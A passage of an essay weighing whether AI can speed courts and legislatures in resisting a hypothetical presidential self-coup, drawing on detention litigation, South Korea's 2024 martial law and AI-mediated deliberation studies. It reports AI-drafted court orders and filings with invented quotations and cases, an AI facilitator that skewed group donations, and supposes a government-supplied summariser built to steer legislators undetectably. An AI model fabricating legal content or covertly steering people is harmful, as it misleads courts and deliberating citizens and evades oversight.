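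Using AI to help thousands of citizens sue over an unlawful order may therefore do less good than hoped. Thousands of weak complaints could keep the court from getting to the hospital's strong one. Against the Friday order, one good complaint in front of an available judge would be more useful than many weak ones.

### Why Minnesota was faster than Mississippi

Judges in Minnesota often ruled on immigrant detainees' petitions in less than two weeks, while those in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more, according to *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026), a ProPublica analysis of more than 70,000 petitions.

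The number of cases doesn't explain the gap. Minnesota had a dozen petitions in 2024 and more than 700 in about two months around the start of 2026. Mississippi's southern district received about 570 in eight months. Courts in California and Florida have had thousands of petitions and usually closed them within weeks.

Differences in the law don't explain much of it either. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi and Louisiana, upheld the detention policy, but so did the Eighth, which covers Minnesota. Minnesota's surge came early, so its judges may have decided many cases before the Eighth Circuit ruled. Even so, a court that considers itself bound to side with the government can deny a petition as quickly as another court can grant one.

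How courts divide the work seems to matter more. *Some federal judges are scrambling to decide the fate of thousands* (Joshi, 2026) reports that a single judge, David Bramlette, handles all the detention petitions in Mississippi. By about the end of June 2026, he had closed fewer than 3 percent of them and had not decided one on its merits since at least October 2025. When the court redistributed its cases after another judge retired, it left all the western division cases with Bramlette.

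Other courts reorganised. A federal judge in Georgia issued a standing order for all petitions with a certain factual pattern and authorised magistrates (junior judges) to grant them. That court had decided more than a third of its petitions. In the middle district of Louisiana, the chief judge let more judges take these cases and appointed a public defender to help detainees without a lawyer. The court had decided about 15 percent, below the national average of about a quarter. That was still at least five times the rate of Bramlette, who is under the same appeals court. Courts serving parts of Minnesota, Michigan, Illinois and Nebraska had decided more than half.

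The Georgia order is a standing rule in the sense used earlier. The judge settled the common legal question once, so the magistrates only had to check whether each petition matched the pattern. These cases suit that approach because they often need no hearing once the government has responded and the detainee has replied, a lawyer told News From The States.

None of this fully explains why Bramlette has decided so few petitions. About 70 a month is a heavy load for one judge, but most judges with a heavy load still decide some of their cases. Bramlette did not respond to Joshi's request for comment.

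There is no sign that Minnesota's judges were faster because they had better AI. Faster drafting would also have done little for detainees in Mississippi. Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to prepare a petition from two days to two hours. A detainee whose judge takes two weeks would wait just over 14 days in total instead of 16, and one whose judge takes three months would wait just over 90 days instead of 92.

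The government deported some detainees before courts ruled on their petitions, and others asked to leave because they couldn't bear the wait. A lawyer in Mississippi told Joshi that he had asked the court to dismiss many of his clients' petitions for this reason.

The government can also influence which judge gets a case. Detainees have to file in the district where they are held. If officials move them before they file, they have to file in the new district, and in practice detainees who have already filed often file again after a move. Some detainees in Mississippi wondered whether the government had sent them there to stall their cases, though nobody has shown that it did. The federal court for the Middle District of Louisiana now forbids the government to move detainees out of the district while their petitions are pending. A president who arrested opposition leaders on Friday night could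 fly them to the district with the slowest court in the country by Saturday morning, and the speed of the average judge would then make little difference to them.

### Brazil

In Brazil, both courts and lawyers have taken up AI on a large scale. In December 2024 the Supreme Court introduced MARIA, a tool that summarises cases and drafts reports for staff to check, and many lower courts have their own tools. Lawyers use AI to write claims. Schneier and Sanders chose Brazil as an example of an arms race because both sides use AI.

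Judging by the totals, the courts closed cases faster than new ones arrived in 2024. The National Council of Justice, which oversees them, counted about 39 million new cases that year, up from about 35 million the year before. Courts closed about 45 million, and the backlog fell from roughly 84 million to 80 million.

AI doesn't account for all of this improvement. A rule adopted in 2024 lets judges close small tax-collection cases that have stopped moving, and they closed millions of them. As in Georgia, people changed what judges had to do in each case. The growth in filings has other causes too, so the totals don't show how much either side gained from AI. The courts are still slow despite their higher throughput. At 45 million cases a year, they would need about 21 months to clear the existing backlog even if nobody filed another lawsuit.

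### Mistakes by judges and government lawyers

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in the same Mississippi district as Bramlette, issued a temporary restraining order against a state law that banned diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The state's lawyers noticed that the order listed plaintiffs who had not sued and quoted words that weren't in the law. Wingate replaced it within days.

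He explained in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The court had then put the draft on its public docket before the usual review. The corrected order still blocked the law.

This kind of mistake would be more dangerous in a self-coup. Officials deciding whether to obey a judge or the president would be reading an order that misquoted the law, and the president's office would point that out to them. A corrected order two or three days later might come too late to win them back. Courts are also most likely to make such mistakes in restraining orders, because everyone is in a hurry. The few hours the clerk might have saved by skipping the review were not worth the risk.

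Government lawyers have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* reported that the Justice Department had cited invented cases in an immigration detention dispute. Judges have to check citations from both sides, which takes up some of the time that AI saves on drafting.

Part of that checking is easy to automate. A program can search a legal database for a cited case in seconds, which would catch wholly invented ones. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument requires reading it, and AI can make mistakes there too.

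### Should courts test AI themselves?

Federal court guidance, as Shah and Levy describe it, bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest that the courts could relax it. Otherwise, they argue, lawyers and litigants will keep producing documents faster while the number of people who can decide cases stays the same. They also suggest sending simple cases to magistrates or to a new lower court that would rely mostly on AI. A judge could use AI just to read and sort papers without settling whether an AI could issue rulings.

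Before relying on AI even for that, courts could run their own tests of the tools instead of trusting the vendors' figures. Detention petitions would suit such tests because tens of thousands of them depend on the same few facts, such as when the person entered the country, how long they have been in custody and whether they have had a bond hearing. A court could have a tool extract those facts from a few thousand closed petitions and compare its answers with what the judges found. It could add invented citations to some of the papers to see whether the tool catches them. It could also time the clerks with and without the tool, including the time they spend checking its work.

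Such a test would have caught a tool that made things up, but it might not have prevented Wingate's order. The drafting tool made the errors, but someone decided to publish the order without a review. A test would therefore have to cover the whole routine, including what clerks do when they are tired late at night. The results would also go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models every few months. And results from closed cases would not reliably predict how a tool would handle the Friday order, which would raise questions that no judge had decided before.

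The strongest reason for courts to run the tests themselves is independence. If the executive chose or supplied the tool that summarised lawsuits against the executive, judges would have to worry about what the summaries left out. Small courts couldn't afford their own tests, but they could share one. Courts would have to do this testing before a crisis, because nobody would have time to evaluate software during a self-coup.

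Sorting petitions is probably the safest place to start. If a tool wrongly put a petition in the simple pile, a magistrate would still read it and could move it. If it wrongly left one out, the detainee would wait as long as before. The court could benefit from something like the Georgia order sooner, and no one would lose a case because of the software.

### When officials don't comply

Michigan Public (2026) reviewed the government's follow-up reports on about 500 successful habeas petitions in Michigan and found that winning did not guarantee a detainee's release. Judges often gave the government a few business days either to release the person or to hold a bond hearing, and told it to report back.

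Some federal judges have concluded that the bond hearings they ordered were predetermined to end in detention, according to Raw Story's *Federal judges reject Trump immigration hearings as 'predetermined' detention schemes*, which summarises reporting by Politico. The immigration judges who hold these hearings work for the Justice Department. Some of the federal judges ordered new hearings, while others skipped the hearing altogether, which removed a step that the government controlled.

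Officials sometimes fail to comply because they can't keep up. In early 2026 the US attorney's office in Minnesota told a court that its civil division was at half strength and working constant overtime. Judge Jerry Blackwell summoned government lawyers to explain why officials had missed several deadlines for releasing five detainees. One of the lawyers, Julie Le, told him she wished he would hold her in contempt so that she could get a full night's sleep. AI could help an office like that, at least by keeping a list of who has to be released by when. Blanche chose instead to add people, and his November memo directs several other divisions, which together have roughly 2,000 litigators, to help with the cases.

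AI helps much less when officials don't want to comply. On Saturday 15 March 2025, lawyers sued to stop the government from deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law from 1798. Judge James Boasberg blocked the deportation of the five plaintiffs that morning, held a hearing in the afternoon, and in the evening told the government to turn around any planes deporting others under the law. Two planes flew on to El Salvador. The government denied that it had violated a binding order, arguing in part that the planes had already left US airspace. In April the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order, ruling that the men should have filed habeas petitions in the district where the government was holding them.

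Without AI, the court went from complaint to order in less than a day. If it had issued the order five hours sooner, the planes might still have been on the ground. But a faster order would have worked only if officials had been willing to keep the planes there.

A judge can fine or jail people for contempt, but the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department. In a self-coup, the president seizing power would also oversee that department. The judge would depend on individual marshals, agency heads and payment clerks choosing to obey the ruling over their superiors.

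A quick ruling would reach those people while more of them were still in their jobs. Suppose that after the Friday order the president replaces a tenth of the original agency heads each day. A ruling on Sunday evening would reach eight out of ten of them, and one after ten days would reach none. The judge could also order the engineers who control the agencies' AI models to restore the old instructions. If the president had already replaced the engineers, the speed of the ruling would make no difference.

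## Legislatures: analysis, quorum and political will

A legislature can take up the Friday order without waiting for a hospital to sue, and it can do things that no judge can, such as cutting off an agency's money, repealing the law the president relied on or removing the president. But its leaders need to know what the order did, and they need a text to vote on. They also need a *quorum*, the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid, and a majority willing to act. AI shortens the research and drafting, but it does little to get members into the chamber or to turn them against a president they support.

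### Keeping up with the executive

Congress has only a small staff to watch the executive's nearly three million employees. In December 2025 New Jersey's chief AI strategist, Beth Noveck, testified in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that committee staffs were about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget offices had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

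AI could partly make up for Congress's shortage of staff. In a December 2024 report, the Committee on House Administration, which supervises the internal operations of the House of Representatives, wrote that AI could give Congress's lean staff capabilities equal to those of the vast agencies Congress oversees. The committee also warned that Congress has usually adopted technology later than the executive, and that this lag would increasingly hurt oversight.

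In the invented case, the first signs of the Friday order might be complaints from people whose payments have stopped. Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, and a caseworker who sees three odd ones may not see them as important. Software that grouped the complaints by agency could reveal the pattern over the weekend. Noveck reports that the British government estimated that 25 analysts needed three months to process 30,000 responses to a public consultation, while AI tools can now sort thousands of comments in minutes. House staff would need an approved tool, though, because House rules forbid them to put constituents' information into a chatbot.

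Committees, like reporters, need to get the agencies' documents before AI can read them. If an official defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold them in contempt, but it normally relies on the president's own Justice Department to prosecute.

### Drafting bills

About a hundred people in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that they prepared 30,494 bills in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, almost three times as many as members introduced. The office now has 78 attorneys. With that many, each attorney would have had to write nearly 400 bills, and together they would also have had to write more than 21,000 amendments.

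Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills they wrote with ChatGPT or Claude. One person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would writing them from scratch. This is one anonymous adviser's estimate, and nobody has published timings, but there is a plausible explanation. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that a drafter has to know whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and that AI would miss such distinctions.

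TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the problem as part of a longer decline in Congress's capacity. For much of the postwar period, the House's main tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned committee staff about every policy choice before drafting. Since the mid-1990s, the tax committee has required legislative text earlier, and more outside groups have supplied it. A chatbot lets an office skip the questioning altogether. The blog suggests that staff would do better to settle the policy by going back and forth with AI before they ask for a bill.

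Congress probably wouldn't need much of this work to answer the Friday order. A resolution condemning the order could fit on one page, and the office could draft it before other requests. Drafting matters more in a slow power seizure, where the legislature has to rewrite a dozen laws that give the president too much discretion.

Opponents can also use automatic drafting to obstruct. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used an algorithm to produce some 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform, and the Senate's presiding officer rejected them. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a 2026 survey of parliaments in the European Union, the Italian Senate lists procedural obstruction among the possible misuses of AI. The Italian Senate and both chambers of the French parliament use AI to sort amendments. This helps with duplicates, but someone still has to rule amendments out of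 order, and a president's allies could appeal against every ruling.

### How much time parliaments have saved

Most parliaments (88 percent, by preliminary figures) have started using AI, according to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the summary of a meeting held by the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Much of the use is informal, with staff and members using tools their parliament hasn't approved.

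In the United States, the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). People familiar with the House's operations said it moved fast partly to keep pace with the executive. AI may be used to help write a bill but not to finalise it. The Senate was assessing about 40 more tools in April 2026 and wanted $2.8 million for licences, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). Each member decides how their own office works, and some have banned AI completely. The two chambers also approve different tools, as a former House aide explains in Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*, so staff working on the same bill may not be able to use the same model.

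Very few measurements exist of how much time AI saves legislatures. A press secretary told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it saves her three or four hours a week, about a tenth of a 40-hour week. In COSAC's European survey, 24 of 33 chambers reported saving time on drafting or research, but COSAC doesn't say how many hours, and 26 chambers named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, which has more experience with AI than most legislatures, launched a set of AI tools called Ulysses in 2018. The tools now send drafting requests to the right specialists, find similar bills and group overlapping amendments. The Chamber's legislative counsel handle more than 20,000 requests a year. Preparing a full summary of a bill and its amendments can take them hours or days, according to the OECD's *Ulysses* (2026), and generative AI now helps with the first draft. The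 OECD lists faster initial processing of bills among the results. But Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks* says that nobody has measured or published any gain in efficiency.

The Brazilian Senate publishes figures on the questions citizens send in for committee hearings, which staff have begun using AI to group. Noveck testified that the Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, and that senators responded to roughly 90 percent. The average rose from about 84 questions per hearing to 157. This is a gain in volume rather than speed, and Noveck doesn't say how much of it came from AI.

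Some of the tools could also fail when a legislature needs them most. One parliament told the IPU meeting that its supplier had switched off its model two weeks earlier, so staff had to find and test a replacement at short notice. The House's version of Copilot refuses to write criticism of politicians. This is sensible for a tool both parties share, but it could hinder an aide drafting a speech on why the president has broken the law.

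### Seoul, 3 to 4 December 2024

At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members, or 151 of 300, ask for it. Shortly after 1 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end it. At about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply.

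AI could have saved very little of that time. The motion was short, and nobody had to investigate because Yoon had announced what he was doing. The police caused much of the delay. They closed the gates, reopened them to members for a while and then closed them again. Some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building while staff piled furniture against the doors. Members in the chamber shouted at Woo to call the vote, but he waited for the motion to be formally submitted because he wanted no flaw in the procedure.

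The soldiers also lost about forty minutes because officers who didn't know what the helicopter flights were for withheld permission to enter the restricted airspace over the capital. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that he had told commanders to drag members out of the chamber. The court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

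A quorum can therefore form within hours if members want one and can reach the chamber. But the margin was fairly small, since the vote would have failed if the police had kept another 40 members outside. Opposition parties also held 192 of the 300 seats, and South Korea is a compact country where many members were already in the capital. In the invented case, the president keeps the order secret and issues it on a Friday evening, when many members may be on flights home. Machines that reliably obeyed the president would also have guarded the gates more strictly than the police did.

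### Voting from outside the chamber

Remote voting would have helped the members stuck outside the fence in Seoul. Brazilian deputies can already cast some votes remotely, with facial recognition confirming their identity, according to Apolitical. In the invented case, members could vote on Friday night instead of flying back on Saturday, which might save a day, far more than AI could save by drafting the resolution faster.

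However, remote voting would also give the president a new target. Soldiers trying to stop the vote in Seoul had to get past a crowd and remove members from the chamber in front of cameras. A government might only have to shut down a server or black out the country's networks, as Iran's did, to stop a remote vote. The parliament would need its own servers and a connection that the executive doesn't control.

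It is also harder to tell whether members are voting freely when they vote remotely. A soldier can stand off camera in a member's home while the software correctly recognises the member's face. Someone might also fool the software with an AI-generated video. Even if nobody did, the president could claim that somebody had, and a general deciding whom to obey would find that harder to dismiss than a claim that 190 people in a televised chamber were fake.

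Courts may also question whether a vote is valid. From 2020 to early 2023, the US House let absent members vote through a colleague. In December 2022 it passed a large spending bill with fewer than half of its members physically present, and Texas later sued over part of the law. A federal judge ruled in February 2024 that the House had lacked a quorum. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2025, more than two and a half years after the vote. Officials who wanted to ignore an emergency vote could use a similar dispute as a reason.

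Remote voting is probably most useful as a fallback when members can't reach the building. The legislature would have to adopt it as a standing rule and practise it beforehand, since using it for the first time during a self-coup would raise all of these objections. Letting members meet in another town would avoid most of the technical risks, but it would take longer.

### When the majority backs the leader

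Members of Congress often get very large bills only hours before a vote, the Washington Examiner notes, and language models help their offices read them. AI summaries might speed up legislatures a good deal if study and debate were the main cause of delay, but the South Korean Assembly's next big decision was delayed for a different reason.

On 7 December 2024, four days after the declaration, the Assembly tried to impeach Yoon. Impeachment required 200 votes, but most of Yoon's party boycotted and only 195 members took part, so it failed. Everyone in the Assembly already knew what Yoon had done, and many had climbed a fence because of it. A week later, after large protests and a defiant speech by Yoon, about a dozen members had changed their minds, and the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes.

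In the United States, the president in the invented case would need even fewer supporters. A majority of South Korea's legislature can end martial law on its own, but Congress usually needs two thirds of the members voting in each chamber to reverse a president's order over a veto. The support of just over a third in either chamber would therefore protect the president. In February 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted within a month to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

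The leaders of a legislature can also keep a majority from acting. During the government shutdown of 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson kept the House from voting for almost eight weeks, from 19 September to 12 November. Members who wanted to force a vote on releasing the Epstein files had collected 217 of the 218 signatures they needed. The last came from Adelita Grijalva, who had won a special election on 23 September, but Johnson did not swear her in until the House returned, which he said was normal practice. Six days after she was sworn in, the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. Faster analysis of the bill would not have shortened the delay.

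Suppose a legislature needs two days to learn what the Friday order did, one day to write a resolution, one day to bring members back and seven days to win the last few votes it needs. If AI does the research and drafting ten times faster, the total falls from 11 days to 8.3. If the president's party holds firm, the resolution never passes, and AI only makes the draft ready on the first day instead of the third.

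AI is more useful to a majority that has already decided what to do. In January 2026, a group of conservative House Republicans presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, written with an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot" (Bloomberg Government, *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan*, 2026). The tool helps them write text that complies with a Senate rule on budget bills, so Democrats have fewer grounds to challenge it. A majority that supports a self-coup could use similar tools to make its laws harder to attack in court.

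AI might still affect political will indirectly. A wavering member could learn by Sunday that the order had stopped payments to 3,000 people in the member's district, which might matter more than a constitutional argument. Thousands of angry calls might also help, but staff would have to judge how many of the callers were real. In February 2024, many congressional offices received calls in the AI-generated voices of people who had died from gun violence, part of a campaign that the Committee on House Administration mentions in its report. That campaign wanted offices to know whose voices they were hearing, but a president's supporters could secretly fake callers who praised the order.

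### Waiting for an election

Voters can replace a majority that won't act, but only at an election. Americans elect the whole House every two years on a date set by law, and the winners take their seats the following January. If the president issued the Friday order just after an election, voters would wait about two years to elect a different House. AI might help them learn sooner what their representatives had done, but it wouldn't bring the election forward.

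Countries that can call early elections still need weeks or months to hold them. After the Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, South Korea had to choose a new president within 60 days, and it voted on 3 June, the last day allowed. Parties need time to choose candidates, officials to print ballots, and voters to hear from the candidates. A country could shorten some of these steps, but a vote held three days after a self-coup would favour whoever already controlled the police and television.

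The fixed calendar also means that a president who takes control in a day still has to win, rig or cancel the next election, and cancelling it would make the seizure obvious. The election gives the opposition a date to organise around, but that helps only if voters can still remove the president when the date comes. Two years is plenty of time to replace election officials and prosecute rivals, especially if AI does much of the paperwork.

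### Approving government AI in advance

Congress could try to keep the Friday order from working by writing rules for the AI that agencies use. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that general rules won't be enough, because legislators can't foresee all the choices that people make when they build and run such a system. These include how to train and test it, what safeguards to add and who may give it instructions. A system that obeys every law can still look for gaps between them, as O'Keefe concedes about his earlier proposal for law-following AI.

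O'Keefe therefore suggests that Congress ban advanced AI from the most dangerous government work unless it has approved the particular system. This work could include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. The president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards and its test results, and Congress would negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law to allow its use. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's hearings for senior officials. Judging one finished system is easier than writing rules for every possible one. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system could face criminal penalties.

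O'Keefe's proposal would make congressional inaction a constraint on the president. Today an agency can often install AI unless Congress stops it, which usually requires overriding a veto. Under the proposal, the ban would stay in place if Congress were deadlocked. Congress could also specify which later changes to an approved system it allowed, so secretly rewriting the system's instructions could break the law. However, useful systems might wait years for approval because legislators disagreed about unrelated issues.

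Congress would need people who understand what they are approving. O'Keefe proposes a new office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties so that each has advisers it trusts. Congress's existing research service is short of tools. It has a backlog of bill summaries, Legis1 (2026) reports, and the Library of Congress, which houses it, has asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

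But O'Keefe admits that more resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". Congress would first have to pass the ban, probably over the objections of a president who would lose power. Even then, a majority loyal to the president could approve any system the president asked for, and could do so in an afternoon if AI summarised the test results.

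## Whether deliberation can be shortened without losing legitimacy

If a legislature approved a president's military AI in one afternoon, critics could fairly say that it had voted with hardly any deliberation. A court that ruled overnight could face the same criticism. If officials and citizens won't accept decisions made this quickly, faster research and drafting won't be enough for institutions to keep up with a power seizure.

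### Why a ruling binds people

Suppose a language model writes a ruling on the Friday order in one minute and gets the law right. People who think AI can't shorten deliberation would say the ruling is good advice but binds nobody, because there was no hearing and nobody is accountable for it. A payment clerk obeys a ruling she dislikes because a judge heard both sides, gave reasons, and can be overturned on appeal or removed from office. She accepts a vote because the legislators listened to objections and have to face the voters.

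Rost (2026) collects several philosophical versions of this argument in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could govern legitimately. David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert is entitled to be the boss. John Rawls asked whether citizens could accept the reasons behind a use of power, and Jürgen Habermas asked whether a law came out of real discussion among free and equal people. An AI that explained its ruling clearly might meet Rawls's test but would fail Habermas's, because for Habermas the discussion makes the decision valid, and the AI has skipped it.

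In Federalist No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued for a quick executive and a slow legislature. He preferred a single president to a council because one man acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. In a legislature, he thought that "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties make members think harder and restrain the majority. He also expected a single president to be easier to hold responsible, since members of a council can blame each other. His case for a fast executive therefore assumed that other people could still hold the president to account, which a self-coup prevents.

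In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that in traditional liberal thought, legislators make rules for the future, judges review past events, and the executive deals with the present. This arrangement works as long as the world changes slowly enough for the rules to stay useful. When the economy and technology change faster, laws go out of date sooner, and legislators give the executive more discretion and emergency powers. If Scheuerman is right, a president planning a self-coup may find many of the necessary powers already in law.

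Hamilton gives a reason to want legislatures slower than presidents, but neither he nor Scheuerman says how slow they have to be. South Korea's Assembly voted to end martial law after almost no debate, and the president complied. The members had one narrow question to answer, and the constitution already specified the legal effect of their vote.

### Which delays deliberation needs

In the early 2000s, Americans began to argue about the rules for allocating donated kidneys. After many rounds of consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables and that both medical staff and patient groups praised. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the 20 years this took as the one serious flaw in a successful process.

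People can't have spent all of those 20 years listening to each other. To find the part that mattered, we can imagine removing a delay and ask whether the losing side would then have a fair complaint.

Faster scheduling easily passes this test. If a court keeps a judge on call and hears the case against the Friday order on Saturday morning instead of Monday, the government's lawyers have to work over the weekend, but they lose nothing they were entitled to. Cutting repetition mostly passes too. When 30 legislators make the same point, dropping 25 of the speeches removes no argument from the debate. But somebody has to decide which speeches are repetitive, and a majority that supports the president could use that power to silence opponents.

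It is harder to say whether reading can be shortened without losing legitimacy. A judge who reads a two-page AI summary of 400 pages might miss the one paragraph that decides the case, and whoever wrote that paragraph would be right to object. If AI finds the relevant pages and the judge reads them, that saves less time but gives the losing side less reason to object.

A court loses legitimacy if it cuts the government's chance to answer, because the judge has then heard only one side. Deliberation also loses legitimacy if it cuts the time people need to change their minds. Nobody knows how long that is, though an experiment with an AI mediator showed that it can be surprisingly short when little is at stake.

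### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group of about five people discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, though they never talked to each other directly. The procedure had five steps:

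1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system held a simulated election with the predicted votes.
3. The participants ranked the best drafts themselves.
4. They wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements.
5. They ranked the revisions and chose between the first winner and the revised one.

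The whole round took about 15 minutes.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. In other groups, people moved towards a shared position after the AI-mediated discussion, and the gap between the larger and smaller camps on a question widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23 to 39 percent. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. However, groups seem to have converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may be due to mediation rather than AI.

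The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

The AI saved little time in these small groups. It wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, but participants still spent most of a quarter of an hour reading, writing and voting. It would save more time in larger groups. Participants' opinions averaged 65 words, so a mediator would need about four and a half hours just to read a thousand of them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a similar case for AI that summarises opinions and moderates discussions, since adding a participant takes few extra resources. Both uses of AI let more people take part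 without reducing the time each person spends.

Participants in the experiments dealt with at most five opinions at a time. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables in stages so that people can check the result at every level. They warn that a statement written for a thousand people at once might have very little content, and that it would be hard to tell whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it.

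The system also had no way to check facts, and the assembly heard no experts. These gaps matter more for a question about what a president has just secretly ordered than for one about the voting age.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper criticism from the scholar Volpe, who says that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to speak for themselves. For example, if the president's party calls the Friday order lawful and the opposition calls it a coup, a statement acceptable to both would probably be an appeal for calm. The legislature would be better off with a narrow majority for a clear resolution.

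### Later trials of AI facilitators

A more recent experiment found less benefit. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had groups of three people chat for five minutes about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations depending on the results. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups tried the task with two kinds of AI facilitator and with none. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but it had little room to do so because most groups agreed closely anyway.

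Participants still preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone. Yet it didn't make members' shares of the conversation more equal, and people sent slightly fewer messages when it was there. Groups with one of the AI facilitators also gave 5.5 percentage points less of their money to the Global Fund for Women than groups without AI did. The transcripts suggest this was because the AI's summaries sometimes repeated one person's unusual proposal, which then became a starting point for everyone else.

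Nobody had told the facilitator to steer the groups, but a president's office that supplied a legislature's summarising tool could design it to steer members. Parisi and colleagues found that people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the outcome, so asking members whether they were happy with the tool would not reveal the steering.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which telling people that AI would help run a discussion made them less willing to join, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study didn't let them try it. People who have used an AI facilitator may therefore like it, while those who stayed away may see the result as somebody else's decision.

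### AI that speaks for citizens

If reading and writing take up most of the time people spend deliberating, a more radical way to shorten deliberation is to let AI do both for them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly. They propose building AI systems and institutions around "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why.

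An opinion poll might record that one group ranks free speech above limits on harmful speech and another ranks them the other way round. A thick model would also record that the first group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and that the second puts safety and dignity first. In a new situation, an AI agent could reason from those values instead of waiting for another poll, and people could trace its decision back to values they had endorsed. One intended use is democratic regulation, where agents would negotiate over matters such as infrastructure in real time. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

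In the invented case, citizens might have told their AI agents years ago that they want an elected legislature to control public money. The agents could conclude within minutes that the Friday order conflicts with this, and millions of them could vote against it before midnight. The president would object that most of the citizens they represented had not considered the order themselves.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a small public website that has tried a simpler kind of AI representative. Each user's AI agent interviews them, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions without asking them again. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them. When one agent adds a statement, the platform provisionally places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and recalculates the winner, so nobody has to wait for a meeting.

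The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Their average similarity score was 0.745 when agents wrote on their own and 0.649 when they wrote after an interview on the specific topic. The interview group had only 33 opinions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with more information about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the views came partly from the models.

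Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invited them to, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform itself ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked, but few users exercised the control that is supposed to make the agent's opinion theirs. The winning statements were also rather vague. AI graders rated them the most representative of the statements produced by ten methods, but gave them only about two out of five for being specific enough to act on.

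The similarity between agents weakens one of the main arguments for including many people. As Rost explains, the philosopher Hélène Landemore thinks that large groups can make better decisions than experts because their members think differently. A million agents that share a few models and begin their sentences the same way would be a large group without much of that variety.

AI representatives could still help with the simpler task of collecting people's opinions. An agent could tell its user on Friday night that the legislature might vote on Saturday, explain the order and ask for an opinion. The user would spend five minutes on it, and the legislature would get views that people had formed about this president and this order.

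### How people see AI judges

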